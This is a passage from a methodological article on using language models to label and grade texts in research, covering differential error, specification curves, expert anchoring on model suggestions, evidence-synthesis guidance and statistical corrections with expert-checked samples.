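Thomas and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a false result would reappear if the researcher had to switch to the next model released. It did not reappear in 32 of 44 cases (73%) in the diet task and 17 of 23 (74%) in the review task. But few set-ups gave a false result in the first place. In the diet task, 24% of all usable results were false, compared with 27% of those that followed a false result on the previous model, so one false result hardly made another more likely. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, which suggests that some set-ups did have a lasting effect.

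On this evidence, it is hard to get recent models to make large errors on simple two-way choices. The experiment provides little evidence on whether Baumann and colleagues' 31% has fallen, because it used only two tasks and did not compare groups of texts. A model that estimates an overall share correctly can still make more errors in one group than in another.

### When the more accurate annotator gives the worse answer

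A simulation shows why accuracy is a poor guide. Yang and Wang made up 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new antibiotic, and had three simulated annotators decide whether each patient's notes mentioned a bad reaction. The drug truly multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 2.7 (an effect of 1.0 in log odds).

| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets 15% of all labels wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
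| 2 | Misses 25% of reactions on the new drug and 1% on the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of reactions on the new drug and 30% on the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The first annotator's random errors shrink the estimated effect. The second annotator is much more accurate but makes the drug look even safer, because nearly all the reactions it misses are in patients who took the drug. The third is almost as accurate as the second but makes the drug look more dangerous than it is, so that the drug appears to multiply the odds of a reaction by about 4.2. The third annotator's estimate is off by 0.43, slightly more than the first's 0.38. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate the problem, so their simulation shows that such distortions are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

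They then reanalysed two published studies with eight models each. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained raters had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores showed that the programme improved social studies essays with an effect size of 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect size was between 0.19 (Olmo 3 7B) and 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B). The benefit was significant with all eight models, so the basic conclusion did not change, but a school deciding whether the programme was worth its cost would get very different answers depending on which scores it used.

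Random scoring errors could explain why every model's estimate was too low. If a model's scores were the human scores plus noise, the effect size would shrink in proportion to the correlation between the two. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, which would reduce the effect from 0.44 to about 0.29, but its actual estimate was 0.35. The model with the highest correlation, gpt-oss-120B at 0.73, gave a lower estimate than Gemma, so choosing the model that agreed best with the raters would not have given the estimate closest to theirs.

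The second study had found that Russian state television linked Russian officials to good economic news more often than to bad, by about 24 percentage points. Some of the models, including gpt-oss-120B, reproduced this result. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result, with officials linked more often to bad news. Gemma had come closest to the human result in the literacy trial, so a model's success in one study doesn't show that it will succeed in the next.

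Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news items. They may have applied different definitions of "attributed to officials", and a more detailed codebook might have reduced the disagreement. The original labels came from crowd workers, not experts, so matching them does not prove that a model is right. But the two models gave opposite results, so they can't both have measured the same thing correctly.

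### Showing the result of every reasonable choice

If the result may depend on the model or the prompt, a team can run all the reasonable combinations and publish every result, which is called a multiverse analysis. Each complete set of choices is a specification, and a specification curve is a common way to do and display the analysis.

For the invented study, the team might choose five wordings, three models and two label orders, which makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 specifications. The team grades all 4,000 texts under each specification and calculates the difference between the simplified and original abstracts. It plots the 30 differences from smallest to largest, with their confidence intervals, and marks under each one the wording, model and order that produced it. Readers can then see whether, for example, all the large differences come from one model.

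The last step is to test the curve as a whole, for instance by randomly swapping the labels "original" and "simplified" within each pair many times and checking how often the swapped data give an equally strong pattern. Such a test can show that the grader treats the two kinds of text differently, but not whether the texts really differ or the grader makes more mistakes on one kind.

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied the method to prompts. They studied simulated survey answers, in which a model plays a voter, rather than text labelling. They defined 2,592 combinations of choices, including the model, the description of the voter, the framing of the question and the temperature, and ran 600 specifications with six models. The models answered three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters.

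The simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third. For gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance in the answers, and the choice of model explained 6.5%. For the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. Framing may matter more here than in Baumann and colleagues' experiment because people also answer survey questions about gun control differently when the emphasis changes.

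Crainic and colleagues also compared the simulated gaps between the parties with those in the real survey. On the questions they considered well posed, the simulated gaps were 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the real ones, even though nearly every specification gave the same direction.

One of the case studies in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, by Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), is a closer match to text labelling. The original researchers had measured how often German politicians expressed communion, a trait that includes warmth and concern for others. They tested several models, chose the one with the best F1 score, and found that politicians from left-leaning parties expressed communion more often. Linde and colleagues reran the analysis with 960 specifications, 288 using prompted language models and the rest using older kinds of classifier.

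Most of the estimates had the same direction as the original. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave consistently lower estimates than the other models. Most of the confidence intervals included zero when the sample was 300 sentences from each party instead of a random 15,000, perhaps largely because it was so much smaller.

The reanalysis also found that some models often failed to return a usable label, which a single successful run would have hidden. One model, Teuken, failed on more than half of the sentences in every specification. The missing labels were unevenly spread across the parties, much as Tian's missing ratings were unevenly spread between humans and AI systems.

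### How to read the curve, and how to cheat with it

The share of specifications that give a significant result depends on which specifications the team included. If 27 of the 30 specifications in the invented study were significant, the team might call the finding "90% robust". Adding ten paraphrases of a prompt that favours the hypothesis would raise that percentage without adding any evidence. *IPMAN* (2026) contrasts counting significant results with asking which choices change the result. As an example of counting, it cites an analysis with 3.6 billion specifications that used counts of significant estimates to argue that political science findings lack robustness. For a grader, asking which choices change the result is more useful. If the effect disappears whenever the prompt defines "unsettled" in detail, the team has learned where to look for the error, however many specifications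 agree.

Choosing the specifications also gives researchers an opportunity to cheat. In p-hacking, a researcher tries different analyses until one is significant and reports only that one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that testing many prompts until the desired result appears is a similar practice. It costs far less than recruiting new human coders, and the published paper doesn't show that it happened. Rerunning the published prompt may well give the same result, so a successful replication doesn't reveal how many other prompts the team tried.

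A team that uses a specification curve can still report selectively if it chooses its 30 specifications after seeing the results of 100. Linde and colleagues therefore recommend preregistering the most important combinations. Baumann and colleagues also want teams to report every model and prompt they tested, including those they rejected. But a team can secretly run a model before it preregisters anything, whereas in an ordinary experiment the data don't exist yet at that point.

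Thomas and colleagues designed their protocol to close this gap. The team preregisters the prompt, the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, then runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can have tried prompts on it beforehand. In their preregistered test, seven set-ups had produced a false result on GPT-5.4, and only one did so on the next model, Grok 4.20. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. In simulations where they added a real effect to the diet data, the next model detected it about as often as the old one did when retested. Waiting for a better model without committing to a prompt offers much less protection, because the team can search for a convenient prompt on the new model too.

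The protocol has a drawback for a team that has carefully checked its grader against expert labels, because the final labels come from a model it hasn't checked. The team can preregister a minimum score on a validation task and skip any model that fails, but that task also needs expert labels. The protocol also protects only against selecting a lucky result. If current models all rate confident wording as stronger evidence, the next one probably will too, and an honest team would get the same false difference between its original and simplified abstracts.

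## What expert checking catches, and whether experts should have the last word

Running more prompts and models shows how much a result can vary, but not which labels are correct. Teams normally ask an expert to judge that. How many errors the expert catches depends on her knowledge and on whether she has already seen the model's answer.

### Four ways to use an expert

| Arrangement | What the expert does | What she can miss |
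|---|---|---|
| Checking everything | Compares every model answer with the text | Items the model left out, and plausible errors |
| Checking a sample | Does the same for a random selection | Rare errors, and every error outside the sample |
| Labelling first | Assigns her own label before she sees the model's | Her own mistakes |
| Settling disagreements | Decides only where two sets of labels differ | Mistakes that both sets share |

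Even an expert who checks every extracted value can miss what the model left out, because she starts from what it returned. If an extractor lists three side effects and quotes a passage for each, she can confirm all three in a minute without learning that the paper reports a fourth. To find it she has to read the whole paper, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save. Supporting quotations, which Simsa and colleagues asked for, help her catch wrong values but may draw her attention away from missing ones.

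Checking a sample of labels gives an estimate of the error rate, but it corrects only the errors in that sample. Suppose the expert in the invented study checks 100 of the grader's 4,000 labels and finds no errors. If 3% of all labels were wrong, she would still find no errors in a sample of 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so she can't rule out that about 120 labels are wrong.

Having people label first takes the most time, and teams that do it use the model more to improve quality than to save work. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted every comparison between methods from a set of papers. GPT-4 then checked their entries, and a person settled each disagreement. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, the reviewers finished their own extraction before looking at the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

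Settling disagreements takes less work if two sets of labels already exist, but it misses errors that both sets share. Suppose the expert and the grader each get 10% of 4,000 yes-or-no labels wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 40 texts, and because there are only two possible labels, they agree on those texts. If half of their errors fall on the same texts, they share 200 errors.

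### Anchoring on the model's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York, using 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. Without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

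The suggestions would have changed a study's findings. Majorities of workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. GPT-4's F1 was also higher against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions (0.79) than against the unaided labels (0.47), although its own labels were the same. The workers felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster.

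Some of the added labels may have been right. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 items for attributes of the speaker, such as sex, and saw the model's answers only after making their own first judgement. An expert then reviewed a set of items chosen mainly because people and the model disagreed. Judged by the expert's final labels, the annotators seldom gave a wrong label (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels) but often missed a correct one (recall was often around 0.5). Recall would be higher over the whole collection, since the reviewed items were mainly the disputed ones. Still, a model's suggestion can remind a person of something she missed. Schroeder and colleagues can't tell which added labels corrected an annotator's omission and which repeated a mistake by GPT-4, because no expert determined the correct labels.

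Experts can also be swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), specialists assigned topics to paragraphs of transcripts. Only 44% of the model's topics matched those that experts had chosen unaided, yet experts who saw the model's topics mostly agreed with them, and worked faster. The clearest figures come from radiology. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions help, and an unusually large share of the suggestions were wrong (12 of the 40 in the main set). Still, experience reduced the effect considerably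 but did not remove it.

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A garbled number, such as one with confused digits | 82% |
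| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules on what counts | 31% |

Showing the codebook's rules on every screen was not enough to prevent errors. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than anchoring. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how alert people stay when errors are rare. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect, and three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably more careful later. People who distrusted AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. When workers had to type in the correct value, they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed.

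Anchoring can also keep an expert from fully removing a false difference between conditions. With the shared prompt in the invented study, the grader mislabels 7% of the originals and 13% of the simplified abstracts, which creates a false 6-point rise in support. Suppose the expert reviews every label with the grader's answer in view, catches 31% of the errors in each condition and adds none of her own. The false difference shrinks only to about 4 points. If the team then treats her corrected labels as the reference standard, the grader appears to be 98% accurate on the originals and 96% on the simplified versions, when the true figures are 93% and 87%.

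Few teams measure this anchoring effect in their own work. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool that experts use to review a model's judgements about bias in clinical trials. The tool can count how many answers the experts change, but its developers leave measuring anchoring to future work.

### Checked extraction in six systematic reviews

Checked extraction has done well in practice despite anchoring. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two processes inside six systematic reviews already under way. In one, Claude (2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified them. In the other, people did all the work. The reviews supplied 9,341 data elements from 63 studies, and the adjudicators did not know which process had produced which answer.

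| | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The checked process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Studies had an average of 148 elements each, and the checked process left about 13 errors per study, compared with 16 for people alone. Both processes left roughly four major errors per study, and missing data were the most common error in both. Nearly all the data entered in either process were correct, but each process missed more than a tenth of what it should have found.

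The advantage in accuracy is small and less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals, 90.4% to 91.6% and 88.3% to 89.6%, are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent. Elements from the same paper tend to be easy or hard together, so the real uncertainty is larger. The marking also involved judgement. The two processes gave different answers for 22.8% of the elements, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so the adjudicators must sometimes have accepted two different answers as correct. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls the reference standard "enhanced human data extraction", so people also set the standard.

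Gartlehner and colleagues' result supports replacing a human first extractor with a model when a person still verifies the output. They did not test unchecked extraction, so their result does not show how the model would perform alone. The checker may have corrected many of Claude's errors or very few.

*Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports that the model on its own reached a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.6% on 117,889 data points. It took 4.5 minutes per article, compared with 64.5 minutes when a person verified the output and about 240 for human extraction. Its recall is higher than that of the checked process in the six reviews, but the papers, variables and reference standards all differ. To measure how much an hour of checking improves the output, researchers would have to score the same output before and after checking.

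*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a protocol from June 2026, comes somewhat closer. One team will extract data from 100 trials in child health by hand, and another will check extractions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also plan to test whether Claude can find errors in its own unverified extractions. The papers are selected at random, but both teams will work on all of them, so this is not a randomised trial of the two methods. An adjudicator will look only at elements on which the teams differ, so an error that both teams make will go unnoticed.

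### How often people are wrong without a model

An error rate of 11% for people alone is not unusually high. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 postgraduate students extract results from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments. The preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), reports errors in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. After a double check, the rates were still 45% and 40%.

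These rates are per trial. If a trial counts as wrong when any of the four numbers in its table is wrong, and errors fall at random, then 60% of trials corresponds to about 20% of the numbers, and 40% to about 12%. Students may also make more mistakes than professional reviewers. Still, in this experiment, which involved no model, a second look by a person reduced the number of faulty trials by only about a third.

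People disagree even more about matters of judgement. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier studies in which human reviewers agreed on 16% to 81% of their assessments of bias in trials.

Trained reviewers also leave things out. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of Elicit, a research tool built on language models, with summaries of 20 trials that one reviewer had written and another had checked. In 29.3% of the comparisons, Elicit gave correct information that the reviewers had omitted, and in 45.7% it lacked something important that they had included. About half of the cases where Elicit gave more involved study design, and Bianchi and colleagues question whether anyone needed the extra detail.

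People and models also tend to notice different mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared several models with specialists on papers about microbes and cancer. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of the four, a miscalculated percentage, and the other models found none. But GPT-5 also found three errors that the evaluator had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two. The models mostly listed the same limitations for a paper, while the experts' lists differed and complemented one another. A second expert may therefore add more than a second model.

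### One person and one model in place of two people

If people and models miss different things, pairing them makes sense. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that a model replace one of them. The second person would instead reconcile the differences between the first person's extractions and the model's.

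They tested Elicit and GPT-4o on 30 articles from three reviews whose data two people had already extracted. Of the 90 answers from each tool, 80 of Elicit's were complete (F1 0.92) and 76 of GPT-4o's (F1 0.90). An answer that lacked a single data point still counted as correct, because under the proposal the tool would work alongside a human extractor, who would already have that point. Four of Elicit's answers and three of GPT-4o's contained fabricated, mislabelled or miscalculated data.

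The study measured how well the tools performed, but nobody carried out the proposed process. Its success depends on how often the person and the model make the same mistake, and on whether the reconciler can tell which is right. Helms Andersen and colleagues report shared errors only for the two tools, which made an identical error at one of the 20 points where at least one of them failed. They treated the agreed human data as correct, so a mistake shared by the people and a tool would count as a success for the tool.

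Under this proposal, the first person still extracts everything without seeing the model's output. Unlike checking Claude's output, this avoids anchoring at the start, but it saves less time.

### What Cochrane and its partners ask for

In November 2025, Cochrane published joint guidance with the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health evidence) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The guidance, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour of the review. Review authors remain responsible for the result, and a person has to oversee the use of AI.

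Authors should report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This includes choosing studies, extracting data, assessing bias, rating the certainty of evidence and writing plain-language summaries, so the requirement would cover all three prompts in the invented study. Authors should give the tool's name, version and date, its purpose, its limitations, any interest they have in it and the steps they took to verify its output. Where practical, they should publish the prompts and outputs. They also have to justify using the tool in the protocol, before the work starts, with evidence that it suits the particular review. If they can't find a relevant evaluation, they may have to run a pilot.

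The statement does not specify a minimum accuracy or how many answers a person must check. It describes weighing risks and benefits as the foundation of human oversight. A team could therefore comply by verifying every number or only a sample, provided it can justify its choice. In Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng calls the statement a "clear, shared standard", but that description fits the reporting rules better than the rules on checking.

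That flexibility is practical because a strict rule written for full reviews might prevent an improvement in rapid reviews. When one person screens abstracts for a rapid review, the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is about 13% by one estimate, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI as a second reviewer could lower it. The more detailed recommendations that the statement relies on, known as RAISE, were still changing in September 2025, and the June 2026 protocol still refers to draft guidance.

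### When the grader can't answer the question itself

A grade may depend on knowledge that isn't in the text, and a grader that lacks it can approve a wrong answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult ones, with reference answers, and the other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered every question, and experts marked each of the 1,200 answers three times. The researchers left out the 14% of answers with no clear verdict.

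Five of the models then acted as graders. In one task, they had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The table shows how well GPT-4o's choices matched the experts' (Cohen's kappa), with separate figures for questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Answer key given to GPT-4o | It had answered correctly | It had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
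| The expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an answer key, GPT-4o graded well only on questions it could answer correctly. On the others, using its own answer as the key made its grading worse, because it then compared each response with a mistake. All five graders did better with the expert's answer, whether they graded responses one at a time or in pairs.

On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.30 to 0.83 once it had the expert's answer, so it had graded them poorly mostly because it lacked the answer, not because they were harder to grade. But part of the rise may have occurred because the experts marked with the same key, and two graders who share a key tend to agree even where it is faulty.

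A model can write the answer key if experts check it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the five graders was 0.69 with expert-written keys, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after experts had confirmed them, and 0.46 with no key. It fell to 0.21 with keys that the researchers had altered to be wrong. Checking matters because unchecked keys can be flawed. In the existing test, 15 of the 40 reference answers by GPT-4 were wrong or reached the right result through faulty reasoning.

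GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Current models would do much better, so there should be fewer questions they can't grade reliably. But the experiment can't show whether they grade well on the questions they still get wrong, which are the ones a team most needs help with.

### The case against putting human labels first

So far, an expert's label has counted as the truth unless someone found a mistake in it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that it shouldn't have this priority. When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both readings. A study that scores models against human labels can't distinguish these cases because it counts every disagreement as the model's error. And if careful people often code the same texts differently,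 the model's "error rate" depends on whose labels the study uses.

They propose testing whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. If it does, the pattern of agreement gives no reason to consider the model the weaker coder. If people and models also have trouble with the same texts, the likely cause is the texts or the instructions. They compared the seven of their 14 political science tasks on which people agreed most with the seven on which people agreed least.

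| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between models and people (alpha), 12 of 13 models | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models matching one person when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models matching one person when the other two differed | 66% | 65% |

The excluded model, Mistral 7B, was the oldest and did worse. Disagreement among the models was about three times as high on texts that had divided the people. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the codebook for a task about references to an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. With the new instructions and the same coders, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the people.

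The evidence on human error strengthens their case. Many published reference standards come from crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than recent models did. A rule that always favors human labels would favor crowd workers' labels even over those of a model that follows the codebook more closely.

### What equal agreement leaves open

The experiment covered only yes-or-no labels, whereas the grader in the invented study has four, including "unsettled", which models tend to do worst on. Each task had only 100 texts. In four tasks fewer than 14% of labels were positive, so a single changed label can move alpha considerably.

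The three human coders were Nakamura, Tan and Yean themselves, who are not specialists in all 14 subjects. They skipped the training and discussion that coding teams normally have so that people and models would work from the same information. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison fair but the human benchmark low. On the harder tasks, the models matched the coders' level of agreement, but that level was poor and, in one task, no better than chance, which is a reason to distrust both sets of labels.

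Specialists labelled some of the texts from two of the studies, and Nakamura and colleagues found no systematic sign that the specialists differed from the three coders more than the coders differed from each other. This is reassuring, but a check this small could easily miss a moderate difference. GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks, which might have made them better suited to models, although the main results held for three studies with original codebooks. The gain from the clearer codebook was measured on one task, in which people were coding the texts for the second time.

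A larger difficulty is that people can disagree about a text that has a right answer. One suggestion in the emissions experiment was technically correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to account for purchased electricity. Only 21% of the workers judged it correctly. Most lacked that knowledge, and the table wasn't ambiguous to someone who had it. If lay people and models misjudge the same texts, the cause may be ambiguity or shared ignorance, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish them. The finance questions show that shared ignorance does occur, since an expert's answer restored most of the graders' accuracy.

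Average agreement also can't reveal differential error, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make most of its mistakes on simplified abstracts.

### Writing the rule and applying it

The case for an expert's authority is much stronger when she defines a term than when she assigns a label. In the invented study, someone has to decide whether a benefit on a secondary outcome counts as support, and how small a change in risk is too small to matter to patients. These decisions determine what the study measures. A model can propose wording or point out gaps, but even if many models suggest a 10% margin, that is no evidence that 10% is right.

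Once the codebook contains everything a coder needs, the evidence for automatically giving priority to an expert's label is weak. Experts get tired and overlook things, and a capable model may apply the same rule about as consistently. Experts' labels deserve more weight when the decision needs knowledge that the codebook leaves out. The team can reduce that need by writing the knowledge down, as the finance professionals did in their answer keys, but can't eliminate it, because people who had the emissions rules on the screen still missed most violations.

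For the invented study, this suggests that the expert should start with the codebook and its borderline cases. She should then label a random sample of originals and simplified versions without seeing the grader's output. After that, she should review the disagreements, preferably without knowing which label is hers. Some will be the grader's mistakes and some her own. Others will arise because the codebook doesn't cover the case, and then the team should add a rule, relabel, and test the grader again on new texts.

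She should also re-examine some of the texts that she and the grader agreed on. If she corrects her labels only where the grader disagreed, the grader's score can go up but never down. Where both readings of a text remain defensible, Nakamura and colleagues would stop looking for a single correct label and calculate how much the result could change depending on which label each of those texts gets.

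## Correcting many model labels with a few expert labels

In the invented study, the expert labels a random sample of the texts. Those labels can be used to measure the grader's accuracy and to estimate how far its totals are off in each condition. The team can then correct for that error in the results for all 4,000 texts.

### The basic correction

With "supports" again counted as 1 and any other label as 0, the team calculates for each condition:

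Corrected share = average grader label over all texts + average of (expert label − grader label) over the checked texts

The first average covers every text, so it has little random error, but it may be biased. The second average estimates that bias. If the checked texts are a random sample, the average gap between expert and grader in the sample equals, in expectation, the average gap over all texts. The grader's labels then cancel out when the two averages are added, so the expected result is the share the expert would have found by labelling every text, however inaccurate the grader is.

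The table applies the correction to the example of 2,000 abstracts, where simplification has no effect but the shared prompt produces more false "supports" labels for simplified texts. The expert checks 100 texts per condition, and the counts are what she would find on average.

| | Originals | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's share of "supports", all 2,000 texts | 39% | 45% |
| Checked texts where only the expert chose "supports" | 4 | 4 |
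| Checked texts where only the grader chose "supports" | 3 | 9 |
| Correction | (4 − 3) / 100 = +1 point | (4 − 9) / 100 = −5 points |
| Corrected share | 40% | 40% |

The correction removes the false 6-point difference only on average across samples. In any one sample, the expert might find six false "supports" labels among the simplified texts instead of nine, and the corrected share would then be 43%.

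### Why the expert can't check only the doubtful texts

The correction assumes that the checked texts represent the rest. More precisely, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) requires the team to know each text's probability of being checked, which can vary between texts but can't be zero.

A team short of expert time may prefer to send the expert only the texts on which the grader reports low confidence. Suppose the grader flags 400 of the 2,000 simplified abstracts, and its errors fall like this:

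| Simplified abstracts | Texts | Missed support | False support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as low confidence | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 1,600 | 20 | 120 |

The expert checks all 400 flagged texts and fixes 120 of the 260 errors. The share of "supports" stays at 45% because the errors she fixed were balanced. The errors that bias the total are mostly false "supports" labels given with high confidence, and she can't detect them from the flagged texts. A model could plausibly make such an error on a short, firm sentence whose interval has been removed.

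If she also checks a random tenth of the other 1,600 texts, she will find about two cases of missed support and 12 of false support, a net correction of −10. Each of these 160 texts represents ten, so the team multiplies by ten and gets −100 texts, or −5 percentage points across all 2,000. The corrected share is again 40%. She can still check a larger share of the flagged texts, provided the others have a known chance of selection.

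When an expert settles disagreements between two coders, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, advise also sending her some of the texts on which the coders agree, since otherwise nobody can learn how often they agree on a wrong label. But if she checks only 1% of these texts, each checked text gets a weight of 100, so a single unusual one can move the result.

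The team should also set the number of expert-checked texts separately for each condition. Fang and colleagues recommend stratifying the expert-labelled subset this way whenever a study will compare subgroups.

### How many expert labels are enough

The uncertainty in the corrected difference depends on how often the expert and the grader disagree. With *N* texts per condition, of which the expert checks *n*, each condition contributes:

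(Standard error)² = *V*(expert) / *N* + *V*(gap) × (1/*n* − 1/*N*)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the expert labelled all *N* texts, and the second is the price of checking only *n*. *V*(expert) is the variance of her labels, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. *V*(gap) is the share of texts on which the two disagree, minus the square of the average gap:

- originals: 0.07 − 0.01² = 0.0699
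- simplified: 0.13 − 0.05² = 0.1275

With 100 checked texts per condition, the variances for the two conditions add up to 0.48 / 2,000 + 0.1974 × (1/100 − 1/2,000) = 0.0021. The square root is 0.046, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. If the team used only the expert's labels, the sum would be 0.48 / 100 = 0.0048 and the interval would be about 14 points either way.

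| Expert labels per condition | Expert labels alone | Grader with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 13.6 points | ± 9.0 points |
| 400 | ± 6.8 points | ± 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 4.3 points | ± 3.6 points |
| 2,000 (all) | ± 3.0 points | ± 3.0 points |

With the grader, 100 expert labels per condition give the same precision as about 227 without it. But the corrected comparison is still less precise than the uncorrected one, which had an interval of only ± 3.1 points. If simplification raised the share by 6 points, a corrected comparison with 100 expert labels per condition would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, and one with 400 per condition about two-thirds of the time. Running the grader on another 20,000 abstracts would barely improve those rates. The number of expert labels needed therefore depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect.

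These figures again come from treating the two conditions as separate samples. If the expert labels both versions of each abstract, a paired analysis could be more precise.

If the grader disagrees with the expert on more than 24% of texts, with errors balanced in both directions, *V*(gap) exceeds *V*(expert), and the basic correction gives a wider interval than the expert's labels alone.

### One correction for both conditions

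A single correction calculated from all 200 checked texts would not remove the false difference between the conditions, because it moves both shares by the same amount. In the example, the correction would be −2 points, the average of +1 and −5, which gives 37% for the originals and 43% for the simplified versions. The average over all 4,000 texts is then correct, at 40%, but the difference is still 6 points. If the expert had labelled only originals, the correction would be +1 point and the shares would be 40% and 46%, which also differ by 6 points.

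A single correction applied to both conditions cancels out when the team subtracts one from the other. The difference and its narrow interval of ± 3.1 points stay the same, so the result looks both corrected and precise. More expert labels don't help, because they only make the wrong correction more exact.

### Three methods built on the correction

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, is the method closest to the formula above. It extends the correction from averages to other estimates, such as regression coefficients. In its basic form, every text has the same chance of being checked.

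Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, corrects each text instead of the total. The team first trains a small statistical model to predict the expert's label from the grader's label and anything else it knows about the text, such as its condition or length. It does this in rotation, so that no text helps to train the model that predicts its own label. Each text then gets a corrected label:

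Corrected label = predicted label + (checked / π) × (expert label − predicted label)

Here "checked" is 1 or 0, and π is the text's probability of being checked. With 100 checks among 2,000 texts, π is 0.05. An unchecked text keeps its predicted label. A checked text with a prediction of 1 and an expert label of 0 gets 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. This value makes no sense as a label for one text, but the correction also stands in for 19 similar texts that nobody checked, so the averages come out right. The team can use these values in an ordinary regression. Each correction stays with its own text, so a regression that compares originals with simplified versions corrects the two conditions separately.

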